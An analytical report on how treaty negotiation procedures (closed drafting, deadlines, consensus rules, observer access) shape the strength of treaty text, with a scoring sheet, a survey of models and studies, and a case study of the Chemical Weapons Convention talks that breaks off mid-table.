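# How negotiation procedure shapes the substance of international technology agreements

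## How treaties are negotiated and how the strength of their text can be compared

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States have made treaties to ban weapons, exchange evidence of computer crime and protect personal data, and they now argue over treaties for artificial intelligence. Before delegates can settle what a treaty will require, they have to settle who writes the draft, who may observe, when the talks must end and how they will make decisions.

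In *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook*, Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues (2024) warn delegates against leaving procedural issues to the lawyers, as many do, because these issues "can have a dramatic effect on the outcome of negotiations". This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. Testing it requires knowing at which steps procedure can affect a text and having some way to tell a strong text from a weak one.

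### From mandate to entry into force

A negotiation starts with a negotiating mandate, the decision that sets its subject, its intended legal form and often its end date. The UN General Assembly or the parties to an earlier treaty may make that decision. The delegates then adopt rules of procedure, which cover how to choose a chair, which outsiders to admit and what majority a vote requires. The majority is usually among the hardest points to settle, because states adopt the rules by consensus, meaning without a vote when no state formally objects, so a single state can block a voting rule. The parties to the UN conventions on climate change and biodiversity never agreed on one, so they apply their draft rules without it and make all substantive decisions by consensus.

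Next comes a first draft. Suppose that states are negotiating a treaty on dangerous laboratories, and one of them proposes this article:

> Each Party shall notify the Secretariat of any serious accident at a facility on its territory within 72 hours.

(A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves the talks and, later, the treaty.) Other delegations dislike parts of the article. They put square brackets around the words they do not accept and add the words they would prefer. After the session the secretariat issues a rolling text, a draft that it updates each time to record what the states have agreed and what they still dispute:

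> Each Party [shall] [should] notify [the Secretariat] [the Parties likely to be affected] of any serious accident at a [civilian] facility on its territory [within 72 hours] [without undue delay].

Four disputes with two possible outcomes each allow sixteen versions of an article, and real drafts can be more complicated. *Texts*, Allan and Chasek's guide to reading negotiation documents, reproduces the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement on climate change as it stood before the last round in 2015. The draft contained six alternatives, including "below 1.5 °C" and "as far below 2 °C as possible", and did not show which countries supported each. The final treaty set a goal of "well below 2 °C", with efforts towards 1.5 °C.

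Delegates clear most brackets in smaller, informal meetings. One format for the final stage, the "Vienna setting", has its own entry on InforMEA, the UN's portal on environmental treaties: each large negotiating bloc sends only one or two people, with authority to make a deal for the whole bloc. In the laboratory talks, a few delegations meet on two evenings and trade. The states that wanted "should" give it up. The states with military laboratories agree to drop "civilian" if they get an exception clause, which is a provision that removes a field such as national security or lets a party depart from a duty. The chair then puts forward a chair's text, a complete draft with the chair's own compromises on whatever is still in dispute:

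> Each Party shall notify the Secretariat of any serious accident at a facility on its territory without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. This duty does not extend to information whose disclosure would harm the Party's essential security interests.

On the last night one delegation asks for a small change, and at two in the morning nobody wants to lose the treaty over it. The second sentence now ends:

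> ... information whose disclosure the Party considers harmful to its essential security interests.

Another state could have disputed whether a disclosure would do harm. It can hardly dispute what a government considers.

DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish a treaty's form and content. Adoption alone does not bind any state. A state that signs the treaty takes on a limited duty, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, not to defeat its object and purpose. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, argue that signature also puts pressure on national parliaments to ratify, but this pressure does not always lead to prompt ratification. In the three months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the number of signatories to a UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose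 from 42 to 131, but many of those states were slow to ratify it.

Ratification is the later act by which a state accepts the treaty as binding, in most countries after approval by the cabinet or parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The Convention on Biological Diversity needed 30 ratifications, the Minamata Convention on mercury needed 50, and the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties together accounting for an estimated 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or modifies a provision for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Many treaties also let a party withdraw after giving notice.

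### Four choices about procedure

The first draft determines which points are the default and which ones a delegation has to fight to insert. Allan and Chasek report that states sometimes argue at length over whose version to start from. For the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, the negotiating committee asked the secretariat for a basic text. For the Biosafety Protocol, the secretariat wrote only the less controversial provisions, and governments sent in proposals on the key issues. Kulovesi and colleagues report that this led to a very cluttered draft on the eve of what was meant to be the last session. Drafting can later pass to a small group or to the chair. Small groups commonly work in English without interpretation, which favours delegates who can compose English treaty language on the spot.

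An observer is a participant without decision rights, such as a campaign group, a company, an international body or a state outside the treaty. More than 14,000 observers attended the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, alongside nearly 22,000 government representatives. Under the usual rule, observers may attend unless a third of the parties present object, but they may not negotiate text. Their right to attend is weakest where the drafting happens. In the climate talks, the chair of a contact group, a working meeting on a single issue, can close it to observers at any point. Closed drafting takes place in meetings that only negotiating states, or some of them, may attend, usually without a public record. It could affect the text in either direction, because a delegate whom nobody is watching can concede a point or block one without embarrassment. Researchers have studied this effect using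 both formal models and statistics.

An end date forces delegates to choose between an imperfect text and no text. Late in the talks they often resort to "constructive ambiguity", wording that each side can read in its own way. Kulovesi and colleagues advise against it where possible, since a treaty's compliance committee may later have to pick a reading that the negotiators never expected. If talks have no end date, however, a state that is content with things as they are can wait.

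Under a consensus rule, a single state can block a decision. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the parties could not agree to adopt the political deal that leaders had struck there, so the conference only "took note" of it. Votes are very rare even where the rules permit them, but a voting rule can still matter because a delegation that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle.

These choices are hard to separate in practice. A tight deadline pushes the difficult articles into small groups, which also changes who drafts the text and who can observe.

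### A sheet for textual strength

Textual strength means how much a treaty text binds its parties. The best-known scheme for judging this comes from a team of political scientists and lawyers. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place agreements on three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. It runs from an unconditional duty, through duties with escape clauses and mere exhortation, down to an explicit statement that the document has no legal force.
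- Precision is the degree to which the rules define, without ambiguity, the conduct that they require, authorize or forbid.
- Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

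Three dimensions are too few to track how a clause changes between drafts. Abbott and colleagues count both escape clauses and weak verbs under obligation, but delegates trade one for the other, as the laboratory negotiators did when they removed "should" and added the security exception. A single score for obligation could hide that trade. Delegation similarly covers both monitoring and courts. *Agree to Disagree* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) offers a precedent for a finer list. It grades the precision of five ozone and climate agreements with an index of six criteria, including reporting and sanctions. This report's own scoring sheet, below, has six items, each worth 0 to 2 points.

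| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of duties | "should", "may" | "shall" with a softener, such as "shall endeavour to" or "shall, as appropriate" | plain "shall" |
| Precision | nobody could tell whether a party complies | some terms or limits left open | defined terms and fixed limits |
| Scope and exceptions | a large field left out, or an exception that each party judges for itself | a limited field left out, or an exception that others can contest | the whole subject, with no exception clause |
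| Monitoring | none | parties report on themselves | others check, for example by inspection |
| Institutions with powers | none, or a body that only receives papers | a body that can recommend | a body that can take binding decisions |
| Limits on opt-outs | free use of reservations, or exit at once | partial limits, or silence | no reservations, and exit only after a year's notice or more |

The monitoring item covers verification procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for checking whether parties comply. A treaty that doesn't mention opt-outs earns a point because the general law of treaties then applies. That law rules out reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and it allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

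The adopted laboratory article can now be set against an invented rival:

> Each Party shall notify the Secretariat within 72 hours of any accident of a kind listed in Annex 1 at a civilian facility on its territory. The Secretariat may inspect the site, and the Conference of the Parties may recommend measures. No Party may make a reservation to this Article. Withdrawal takes effect one year after notice.

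| Item | Adopted article | Rival article |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of duties | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 1 | 2 |
| Scope and exceptions | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 2 |
| Institutions with powers | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on opt-outs | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

Both articles use a plain "shall", so they rate equally on the verb alone. The score for scope is more debatable. The rival article scores higher even though it excludes all military laboratories, because everyone can see what it excludes. The adopted article lets each government decide what to exclude, including civilian sites. A reader concerned mainly with military laboratories might well reverse that score.

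The sheet has other weaknesses. The total gives equal weight to quite different things, so the separate items are more informative than the sum. The scale is also coarse. The first proposal set a fixed limit of 72 hours and the chair's text a soft one, yet both score 1 for precision because neither defines "serious accident". Nor does the sheet measure how demanding a duty is, so a limit of 72 days would score the same for precision as one of 72 hours. Abbott and colleagues leave stringency out of their scheme too. The written discussion of each clause has to cover it.

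### Strength, effect and cause

The strength of a treaty's text is separate from its effectiveness, which is whether the treaty changes what states do. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition so that it can be used to study whether legal form improves compliance. They also note that a precise rule need not constrain more than a vague one. A "drive slowly" sign may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40.

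A strong text can also take effect too late. In December 2012, states adopted the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission commitments for a second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by 144 states and entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period it covered. States can comply fully with a weak text and change very little. Kassab and Zaki raise this worry and find that vague agreements are associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions, but with only five agreements it is hard to separate the effect of vague text from that of an agreement's other features.

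Explaining why a text is strong or weak is harder still. There are few technology treaties to compare, and they differ in subject, decade, membership and stakes as well as in procedure. Even a perfect correlation between closed drafting and weak text would prove little about cause, because powerful states may have wanted both. A government determined to avoid inspections has good reason to insist on consensus and private meetings from the first day. Its wishes would then explain both the procedure and the text, and a different procedure might have produced the same text, or no treaty.

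Allan and Chasek describe negotiated texts as products of power relationships, citing the Paris Agreement, whose provisions owe much to what the United States needed for ratification. They also show that a text can be weak for reasons outside its own negotiation. The UN's 2015 development goal on climate change looks weak on its own, but many countries kept it that way because they did not want to prejudge the parallel Paris negotiations.

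Comparing drafts of the same clause before and after a change of procedure, such as shutting out observers or having the chair take over the drafting, removes part of the problem. The technology stays the same, and the states and their interests mostly do too. On the scoring sheet, the laboratory article scores 7 as first proposed, 6 in the chair's text and 5 on adoption. It lost the first point during the private evening meetings and the second on the last night, both on scope and exceptions.

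The earlier brackets then help to separate the effect of procedure from that of power. If the security exception was already in the rolling text and the military powers supported it, it might have been adopted even without the private meetings. If it first appeared in those meetings, the case that procedure affected the outcome is stronger. The invented example gives mixed evidence. The bracketed "civilian" shows that the interest behind the exception existed from the start, but the exception that came out of the private meetings is broader than "civilian" was. A second article that stayed in the open meeting would serve as a rough control. If it weakened just as much over the same weeks, the private meetings are probably not the explanation.

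The effects of closed meetings, hard bargaining and time pressure are hard to separate, because chairs tend to close the doors when the hardest issues remain and the end date is near. Researchers can usually get the first public draft and the final text, according to Allan and Chasek, but may never see the versions in between. Those two texts don't record last-minute trades between unrelated articles. Wording that a campaign group proposed may also appear in a treaty because a government already wanted it. Statements, meeting reports and interviews with participants can fill some of these gaps. Without them, researchers can tell from a fall in the score when a clause weakened, but not why.

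## What theory and statistics say about closed doors, deadlines and observers

Few formal models, laboratory experiments or statistical studies of negotiating procedure cover textual strength. Most cover whether talks end in a deal, who gains from it, how long it lasts or how many decisions an organization takes. Their results need some interpretation before they can be applied to a treaty clause, and the results on deadlines and observers conflict with each other.

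### Closed doors

The political scientist David Stasavage modelled the choice between public and private talks in *Open-door or closed-door* (2004). In the model, representatives bargain with one another on behalf of their publics. A public does not know whether its representative shares its interests or serves someone else's. It sees every position the representative takes if the talks are open, but only the result if they are closed.

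A representative in open talks therefore has to think about appearances as well as the deal. An early concession may be best for the country, but it is also what a disloyal representative would make. To look loyal, the representative postures, taking a harder line than they would in private, and this makes the talks more likely to fail. Closed doors remove the reason to posture, but they also make it easier for a disloyal representative to give things away, because the public cannot tell who conceded what.

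Some invented numbers for the laboratory treaty show how the two effects trade off. A sensible compromise is worth 6 points to the country. Holding out brings a text worth 10 points with a probability of 40%, and otherwise the talks collapse and the country gets nothing, so holding out is worth 4 points on average. In private, a loyal delegate takes the compromise. In public, the same delegate holds out if a reputation for loyalty matters more to them than the 2 points the country loses. A delegate who secretly works for the laboratory industry also holds out in public, for cover. In private, that delegate comes home with a text worth 2 points and blames the other side. If *q* is the share of disloyal delegates, then:

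- open doors give the country 4 points on average;
- closed doors give it 6(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 6 − 4*q* points on average.

Negotiating behind closed doors is better for a country as long as fewer than half of its delegates are disloyal. The public gains more from watching its delegates when it has more reason to distrust them.

Stasavage derives four hypotheses from the model about the relative benefits of the two arrangements and which actors will prefer each. The evidence comes from eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and the more recent one over opening meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers. These disputes are better evidence of who wanted openness and why than of how openness affects the content of a decision.

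Fingleton and Raith argue more firmly for closed doors in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, the principals (the people for whom the agents bargain) are unsure how skilled their agents are, where skill means the ability to judge what the opponent wants. Skilled agents have a better idea of when the other side will give way, but unskilled agents can press hard anyway to look skilled. Unskilled agents therefore bargain more aggressively when observed than in private, which makes delay or breakdown more likely, so closed doors are more efficient in the model. This result depends on the assumption that agents differ only in skill. The model does not include disloyal agents, whose abuses scrutiny might prevent.

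Both models are about whether the parties will agree, not how strong the agreed text will be. Its strength probably depends on who is watching. Suppose a government would accept inspections of its laboratories but its industry objects loudly. Behind closed doors, the government can agree to inspections, which makes the text stronger. If the government would rather avoid inspections and campaigners who want them are watching, it can drop them behind closed doors with little political damage.

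A private deal can also harm people who took no part in the negotiation. Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, looked for such harm in the World Trade Organization (WTO). A government that complains about another member's trade barriers must first consult that member in private. About 63% of disputes never reach a panel ruling. About half of those end in an agreed solution, and in the rest the complainant drops the case. Other members rarely learn the exact terms of these early settlements, but anyone can see what happens to trade afterwards. Kucik and Pelc therefore compared trade flows, product by product, after all disputes over goods between 1995 and 2011.

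The complaining country gained significantly more trade than other members after a private settlement, but not after a public ruling. WTO principles prohibit this kind of discrimination. The pattern remained when Kucik and Pelc accounted for disputes that mainly concern the two parties. Third parties, which are other members with a right to sit in on the consultations, reduced the gap. They also make a deal harder to reach. Kucik and Pelc cite earlier work by Busch and Reinhardt in which the presence of third parties cut the odds of settlement by more than half.

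Parsons and colleagues (2022) reran Kucik and Pelc's analysis with the original data and code and reproduced most of the seven claims they checked. One central coefficient was 0.0516, just below the range of 0.053 to 0.071 that they would have accepted as an approximate match. This small discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effects.

Unlike a WTO settlement, a treaty can be read by everyone. Kucik and Pelc attribute the problem mainly to the secrecy of the outcome, not of the talks, so their finding may overstate the danger for treaties. But states outside a small drafting group may first see the text when it is too late to reopen it. People without any delegation, such as suspects whose data the police exchange, are even worse off.

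### Deadlines

At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students took part in an experiment on bargaining under time pressure. Each student first took a general knowledge quiz and then, in an anonymous pair, played one of two department heads dividing a salary budget. The students read that in the past the better performer had received 14,000 points out of 21,000 and the other 7,000. A die roll set the new budget at either 15,000 or 27,000 points. Pairs had either ten minutes or 90 seconds to exchange offers and messages freely, and both students got nothing if they failed to agree in time.

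| | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that reached no deal | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Share of deals made in the last five seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Better performer's average share in a deal | 59% | 60% |

In a smaller group with only 45 seconds, 38.1% of pairs failed to agree. Typing speed was not the main obstacle, since even the pairs with 90 seconds made about five proposals. The shorter deadline seemed to do more harm when the two opening offers were far apart, though the evidence was inconclusive. The shorter deadline also made an exactly equal split less likely but left the average division almost unchanged. Overall, the deadline affected whether the students reached a deal much more than it affected the terms.

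Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a meta-analysis, *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*. They found that high time pressure led to more concessions and made agreement more likely. The effects were weaker when the opponent was inflexible, and the effect on negotiators' strategy was weaker when the talks were complex.

These exceptions partly reconcile the two results. In the experiment in Turkey, the better performer could reasonably argue for the earlier two-thirds share and the other student for an equal split, and many pairs began from those positions. A short deadline may push people to agree when their positions are close but leave them deadlocked when they are far apart. Diplomats' experience of repeated negotiation may also matter. In an earlier experiment with take-it-or-leave-it offers, people rejected about 60%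 of offers under time pressure, compared with 20% without it, but the difference disappeared as they played further rounds.

In *Time to agree*, Pinfari (2010) studied 68 episodes of real negotiations in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. High time pressure was associated with both broad and limited agreements, so it did not predict how much the parties would settle. Agreements reached under little or no time pressure were consistently more durable, and complex talks in particular were more likely to produce a lasting deal without a pressing deadline. In proximity talks, mediators typically carry messages between delegations staying close together. From case studies that included the Dayton talks on Bosnia and the Camp David talks, Pinfari concluded that time pressure works in this format only on narrow, well-defined deadlocks.

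Pinfari's results leave some doubt about whether hard deadlines make deals fragile. Mediators may set them for the conflicts that are already the most dangerous, where deals would be more fragile anyway. Durability is also different from textual strength. A vague peace agreement can last because neither side wants to test it.

Results from two-person experiments may not apply to treaties. The students lost everything if they failed to agree, whereas a state that prefers the status quo loses nothing when treaty talks collapse. A deadline helps that state under a consensus rule, because it can wait while the states that want the treaty become more anxious, and then demand concessions in return for its agreement. The students' deadline was also absolute, while diplomats can add another session, and delegates who expect an extension have less reason to concede.

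The most important difference is probably that the students were dividing a sum of money, which cannot be left ambiguous. Treaty negotiators who are far apart can choose vague wording, add an exception clause or leave the subject out. Some of the pressure that made deals fail in the laboratory could therefore produce weak clauses in a treaty. Counting signed treaties would then make deadlines look more useful than they are.

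### Observers

Böhmelt and Betzold (2013), in *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations*, asked whether states commit themselves to more when environmental groups take part in the talks. They used a database of international environmental regimes from 1946 to 1998, in which experts had coded each regime. Their first measure of participation is a scale of how much access the groups had to the official negotiations. The second is the effective number of groups, which gives less weight to groups with little access:

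*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + ... + *s*ₙ²)

Here *s*₁ is the first group's share of the groups' total access, *s*₂ is the second group's share, and so on. If two groups have an access score of 1.5 each and a third has 0.5, their shares are 1.5/3.5, 1.5/3.5 and 0.5/3.5, and the effective number is 2.58 instead of 3. Three groups with equal access always count as 3, whether they all score 0.5 or all score 1.5, so the effective number does not measure how much access they had.

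Greater access and a larger number of groups were both associated with deeper commitments by states. Commitments were ranked by level, so the result means that a higher level was more likely, not that groups added a particular number of duties. The two measures also interacted, but not as Böhmelt and Betzold had expected. An earlier version of the work, *The impact of NGOs in international environmental negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold, 2010), used a bargaining model to explain why groups might help. In the model, groups mainly ease states' problems with information. For instance, a delegation that knows little about a pollutant may be more willing to accept a limit once someone has explained the consequences.

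Campaigners also report more influence when they have more access. For *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2015), Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues asked 423 non-governmental organizations active at the UN, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and three regional bodies to rate their own influence on policy from 1 to 10. The statistical models predicted that going from no opportunities for access to many would raise that rating by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at UNEP and 3.6 in the regional bodies. Mobilizing public opinion did not consistently raise the rating.

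These findings rest on organizations' own views of their influence, although Tallberg and colleagues checked for some obvious sources of exaggeration and interviewed 19 officials. Some of that influence may have weakened texts, since the sample included business associations. Supplying information brought influence at the UN but had no clear effect in the regional bodies. Tallberg and colleagues suggest this may be because organizations in the regional bodies worked more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely. If they are right, results from environmental treaties are a poor guide to talks on weapons or police powers.

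Vikberg, in *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, reviewed studies with less favourable findings, such as that consulting outsiders has slowed law-making in the EU. Vikberg then counted the outside organizations attending 15 decision-making bodies in eight international organizations from 1975 to 2017, and the number of policies each body adopted. Overall, attendance had no consistent effect. Ten more outside organizations were associated with about 4% more policies where they could take an active part, for instance by making statements, and about 2% fewer where they could only watch. Very high attendance seemed harmful only above roughly 365 organizations, which only the WTO's Ministerial Conference reached.

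The contrast between speaking and watching is less secure than it looks, because it depends heavily on the WTO. When Vikberg left out the WTO's Ministerial Conference, the result changed sign in the strictest model. Vikberg reasonably explains that leaving it out removes much of the information on bodies where outsiders may only watch.

These studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Böhmelt and Betzold looked at the depth of commitments, Tallberg and colleagues at perceived influence, and Vikberg at the number of policies. Observers could slow a negotiation and still make the resulting treaty stronger. They could also help an organization pass many weak resolutions. Attendance is also a crude measure. A great many non-governmental groups attended the Copenhagen climate conference, but only a small group of states wrote the leaders' deal.

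A more troubling possibility is that success leads to openness. Governments may admit observers when talks are already going well and keep them out when the stakes are high. Böhmelt and Betzold acknowledge that states often refuse to let observers take part, particularly when a bargain matters to them. They checked for reverse causation with a method that estimates several relationships at once, but still claim only an association.

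Vikberg's design deals with part of this problem. It compares two bodies of the same organization in the same year, such as the World Health Organization's Assembly and Executive Board, and relates policies to observer attendance at an earlier meeting. A good year for the whole organization therefore cannot explain the result, though a good period for one body still could. The finding on passive observers also fits poorly with the idea that openness merely follows success. If states opened the bodies that were already working well, more observers should coincide with more policies even where observers may not speak.

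A third factor could also produce both openness and strong commitments. Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi (2015), in *The marginal impact of ENGOs in different types of democratic systems*, point out that the democratic features that give environmental groups more opportunities also independently favour better environmental policy. The same may be true of treaty talks, since a group of democracies might both invite campaigners and want strict rules. Selection and shared causes probably account for some of the positive association in the environmental data, but nobody has shown how much.

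### Predictions for the cases

These models and findings, together with the differences between laboratory bargaining and treaty talks, lead to seven predictions about how a disputed clause changes from draft to draft. The second and fifth are the most speculative.

1. States clear square brackets faster after the drafting moves behind closed doors. If clauses that stay in open meetings advance just as quickly, closing the doors was not the reason.

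2. Closing the doors strengthens a clause if the loudest people watching had opposed the duty, and weakens it if they had supported it. A clause that moves the other way would contradict this.

3. Changes made in a closed group favour the states in the group, at the expense of absent states or of people with no delegation. It would count against this if absent parties did as well out of the closed meetings as out of the open ones.

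4. As the end date approaches, clauses on which states are still far apart become vaguer, acquire exceptions or disappear, while nearly settled clauses change little. A clause that becomes more precise in the last session despite a wide gap would be a counterexample.

5. Under a consensus rule, last-minute concessions go mainly to the states that could most easily live without a treaty. Where a vote is a real possibility, they do so less. The prediction fails if reluctant states give up as much as the others under consensus.

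6. Observers strengthen a clause when they can speak and propose wording while it is still in brackets, and have little effect when they can only watch. The effect is smaller for security and policing than for the environment. Wording that a government had already proposed does not count as evidence of their influence.

7. If observers affect the text, a clause should change after they gain access and move towards what they asked for. If openness only follows success, states will have settled the clause before they let observers in.

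## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1984–1992

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Diplomats spent eight years on one shared draft and settled the hardest disputes in the last eight months, after changing their procedure. World politics had also changed, so the new procedure may have mattered less than it appears from the dates.

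### The forum and the draft

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had 39 member states in 1992 and made every decision by consensus. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes who had access to the talks. The public could attend plenary meetings, but the drafting took place in a committee on chemical weapons and its working groups. States outside the Conference could ask to take part, and any member could refuse them. In 1989 an Arab state vetoed Israel's request to join the committee, and Iraq gained entry only after Iran stopped resisting. Campaign groups could send letters, which the secretariat kept and showed to delegations on request. By 1992, 45 outside states were taking part, according to the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992).

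The committee's rolling text dates from 1984 and took its structure from a complete draft treaty that the United States submitted that April. Delegates recorded some objections in footnotes instead of brackets. They put less mature proposals in an appendix, though even this required consensus. This system preserved their progress from one year to the next, but the committee's mandate covered everything "except for its final drafting", so nobody had the job of finishing the treaty. Most delegations wanted to delete those words, but the United States in particular refused.

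By early 1992 the rolling text ran to at least 220 pages, and about a fifth of it was still in brackets or footnotes (McCormack, *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*).

### The chemical industry without a seat

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, so the treaty would have to provide for inspections of commercial plants. The companies that owned the plants had no seat at the Geneva talks. They worked through their governments and, from 1987, through meetings with the negotiators. In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for around 90% of American production, endorsed the treaty. It also asked for protection of trade secrets and opposed expanding the planned routine inspections.

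In September 1989, 66 states and many industry representatives met in Canberra. The United States and Australia had first proposed a conference on stopping the trade in weapons ingredients. Many non-aligned countries suspected a plan for more export controls, and the hosts changed the theme to support for the treaty. The world's chemical industry declared collective support for a ban for the first time, and its representatives announced a permanent forum to advise the negotiators. Bernauer expected such dialogue to help with ratification later by removing possible sources of opposition in national parliaments.

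Governments and companies also tried out the draft rules at real sites. In its last year, the committee received reports on a Swiss trial inspection, an Australian one at a commercial plant and a Spanish rehearsal of a challenge inspection, which is carried out at short notice at another party's request. In August 1991, chemists from the Asia-Pacific region practised a routine inspection at a chemical factory in Melbourne.

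Some of the final text resembles what the industry had asked for. It includes an annex on confidential information, and routine inspections are lighter where the risk is lower. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, from warfare agents in Schedule 1 to chemicals with large commercial uses in Schedule 3. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also report to the new organization, but inspections there would start only in the fourth year.

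These limits are hard to credit to the industry, because developing countries pressed in the same direction. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the committee's chair, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, explained the origin of many clauses. He traced the essence of the Schedule 3 rules to a paper by twelve developing countries, including China, India and Iran. Even at the end of the negotiations, China complained that the treaty covered far too many plants. The industry's clearest contributions were probably practical knowledge and a promise not to fight the treaty at home.

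### January to September 1992

On January 21, 1992, the Conference gave the committee a new mandate "with a view to achieving a final agreement on the Convention during 1992". It also appointed von Wagner to chair the committee, and he assigned most of the open subjects to other diplomats and kept challenge inspection for himself. Three weeks later, Russia's foreign minister told the Conference that his country could not guarantee that it would destroy its chemical weapons within ten years, the limit negotiators had accepted for years.

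On March 19 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, tabled a complete draft treaty. It kept all the agreed language of the rolling text. For each gap, it either proposed a compromise or left the matter to a commission that would meet after signature. Australia presented it as proof that a full text was possible, not as a rival to the rolling text. Evans also suggested that von Wagner use it to write a chair's text between sessions, and von Wagner did.

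Twenty-three members praised the draft in plenary, and McCormack concludes that the talks would not have finished in 1992 without it. But McCormack's article is openly about Australia's contributions. The committee's own report merely lists the Australian draft among many other documents and names the rolling text as the main basis of the work. The draft clearly showed the chair how to proceed, but it is impossible to know whether he would have worked this out alone, with the same mandate and deadline.

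Von Wagner issued a first version on May 18, which contained the uncontroversial parts of the rolling text and proposed solutions for the rest. In early June a group of developing countries replied with eight papers proposing amendments. The committee then reorganized for two weeks of intensive talks. An ambassador led the work on each subject, and "main advocates" argued the opposing positions. On challenge inspection, for example, a British ambassador led and the advocates came from Pakistan and France. On June 22 von Wagner presented the full chair's text, and delegations took it to their capitals over the recess.

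Fourteen developing countries proposed joint amendments in July, and Russia, Cuba and Peru sent their own. Von Wagner answered on August 7 with a package of changes. Mexico later said that, under one trade in the package, the words "be under the obligation" would be deleted, apparently from the provisions on challenge inspection, provided that the voting rule for the future organization's executive council stayed the same. Mexico saw no logical connection between the two, but no delegation opposed linking them.

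The committee forwarded the revised text on August 26, and the Conference adopted it on September 3, the last day of its session. Some states joined the consensus despite their objections. China listed six serious drawbacks but said it would not object to forwarding the text. Cuba announced a decision "not to break the consensus". Russia said that it could not accept the rules on who pays for inspections or the definition of specialized equipment, and asked the others to leave both open until January 1993. The text stayed as it was, and von Wagner noted only that the later commission would have to take up costs.

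Mexico made the sharpest complaint about procedure. Its delegation said that the wish to finish by "an arbitrarily fixed date" had ended real negotiation after the second version of the chair's paper, and that a proposal on riot control agents such as tear gas was never openly discussed. Mexico still wanted the Conference to approve the text, because delay could jeopardize what the negotiators had achieved. In January 1993, representatives of 130 states attended the signing ceremony in Paris.

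### Why a complete text could close the brackets

Under the rolling text, delegates discussed one disputed clause at a time. Suppose that strict inspections gain Western states 5 points and lose developing countries 2, while a promise to relax export controls does the reverse. The losing side would veto either clause alone, but both sides gain 3 points if they accept the two together. Some delegations offered concessions on condition that others gave way elsewhere, but McCormack found this too slow when dozens of clauses were open. With a complete text, delegates can consider all the trades at once.

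The real trade was much like the invented one. Developing countries objected to the export controls of the Australia Group, 22 states that coordinated their restrictions on weapons ingredients. On August 6, the day before the August package, the group promised to review these controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the treaty. Von Wagner quoted the promise in his final explanations. Iran pointed out that it was weaker than what the developing countries gave in return, because the duties to accept verification were unambiguous, while the removal of trade restrictions depended on good faith.

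A complete text also makes objecting harder and riskier. When a state objects to a clause in a rolling text, negotiators put the clause in brackets and continue the talks. Once the chair has issued a complete text and the session is about to end, a state needs everyone else's consent to change a clause. If it withholds its own consent, it may block the whole treaty and be blamed for it. A compromise from the chair is also easier to accept, because a government can agree to it without giving in to a rival.

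As part of the method, von Wagner postponed some decisions because he believed that no one could settle certain practical questions about industry before inspectors had any experience. His text therefore delays inspections at unlisted chemical plants and lets the parties reconsider them in the third year. Postponement is a sensible way to treat a technical unknown, but it can also remove the brackets around disputed text without resolving the dispute.

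According to the Conference on Disarmament note, the chair's text on most subjects only recorded what delegates had agreed or nearly agreed. The chair had to develop solutions himself mainly on unlisted chemical plants, details of challenge inspection, export controls and the lists of chemicals.

### Challenge inspection from draft to draft

Routine inspections cover only the sites that a state declares. A party that suspects another of hiding something at an undeclared site can request a challenge inspection by international inspectors. Negotiators disagreed about how quickly the inspectors should arrive, what they could see and who could stop them.

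| Version | Time limits | Access | Power to stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, 1984 | 48 hours' notice | no right of refusal at government sites, but a right of refusal at other sites | a panel of five states had to approve the request |
| Working papers, 1989 | "without delay", with 24 hours to agree on any alternative to full access | full in principle at any site | no right of refusal, but safeguards against abuse unsettled |
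| Chair's text, June 1992 | 12 hours' notice of the site, then access within 48 hours normally and 120 at most | full in principle at any site, but the host may shield sensitive places and information | three-quarters of the executive council, within 12 hours |
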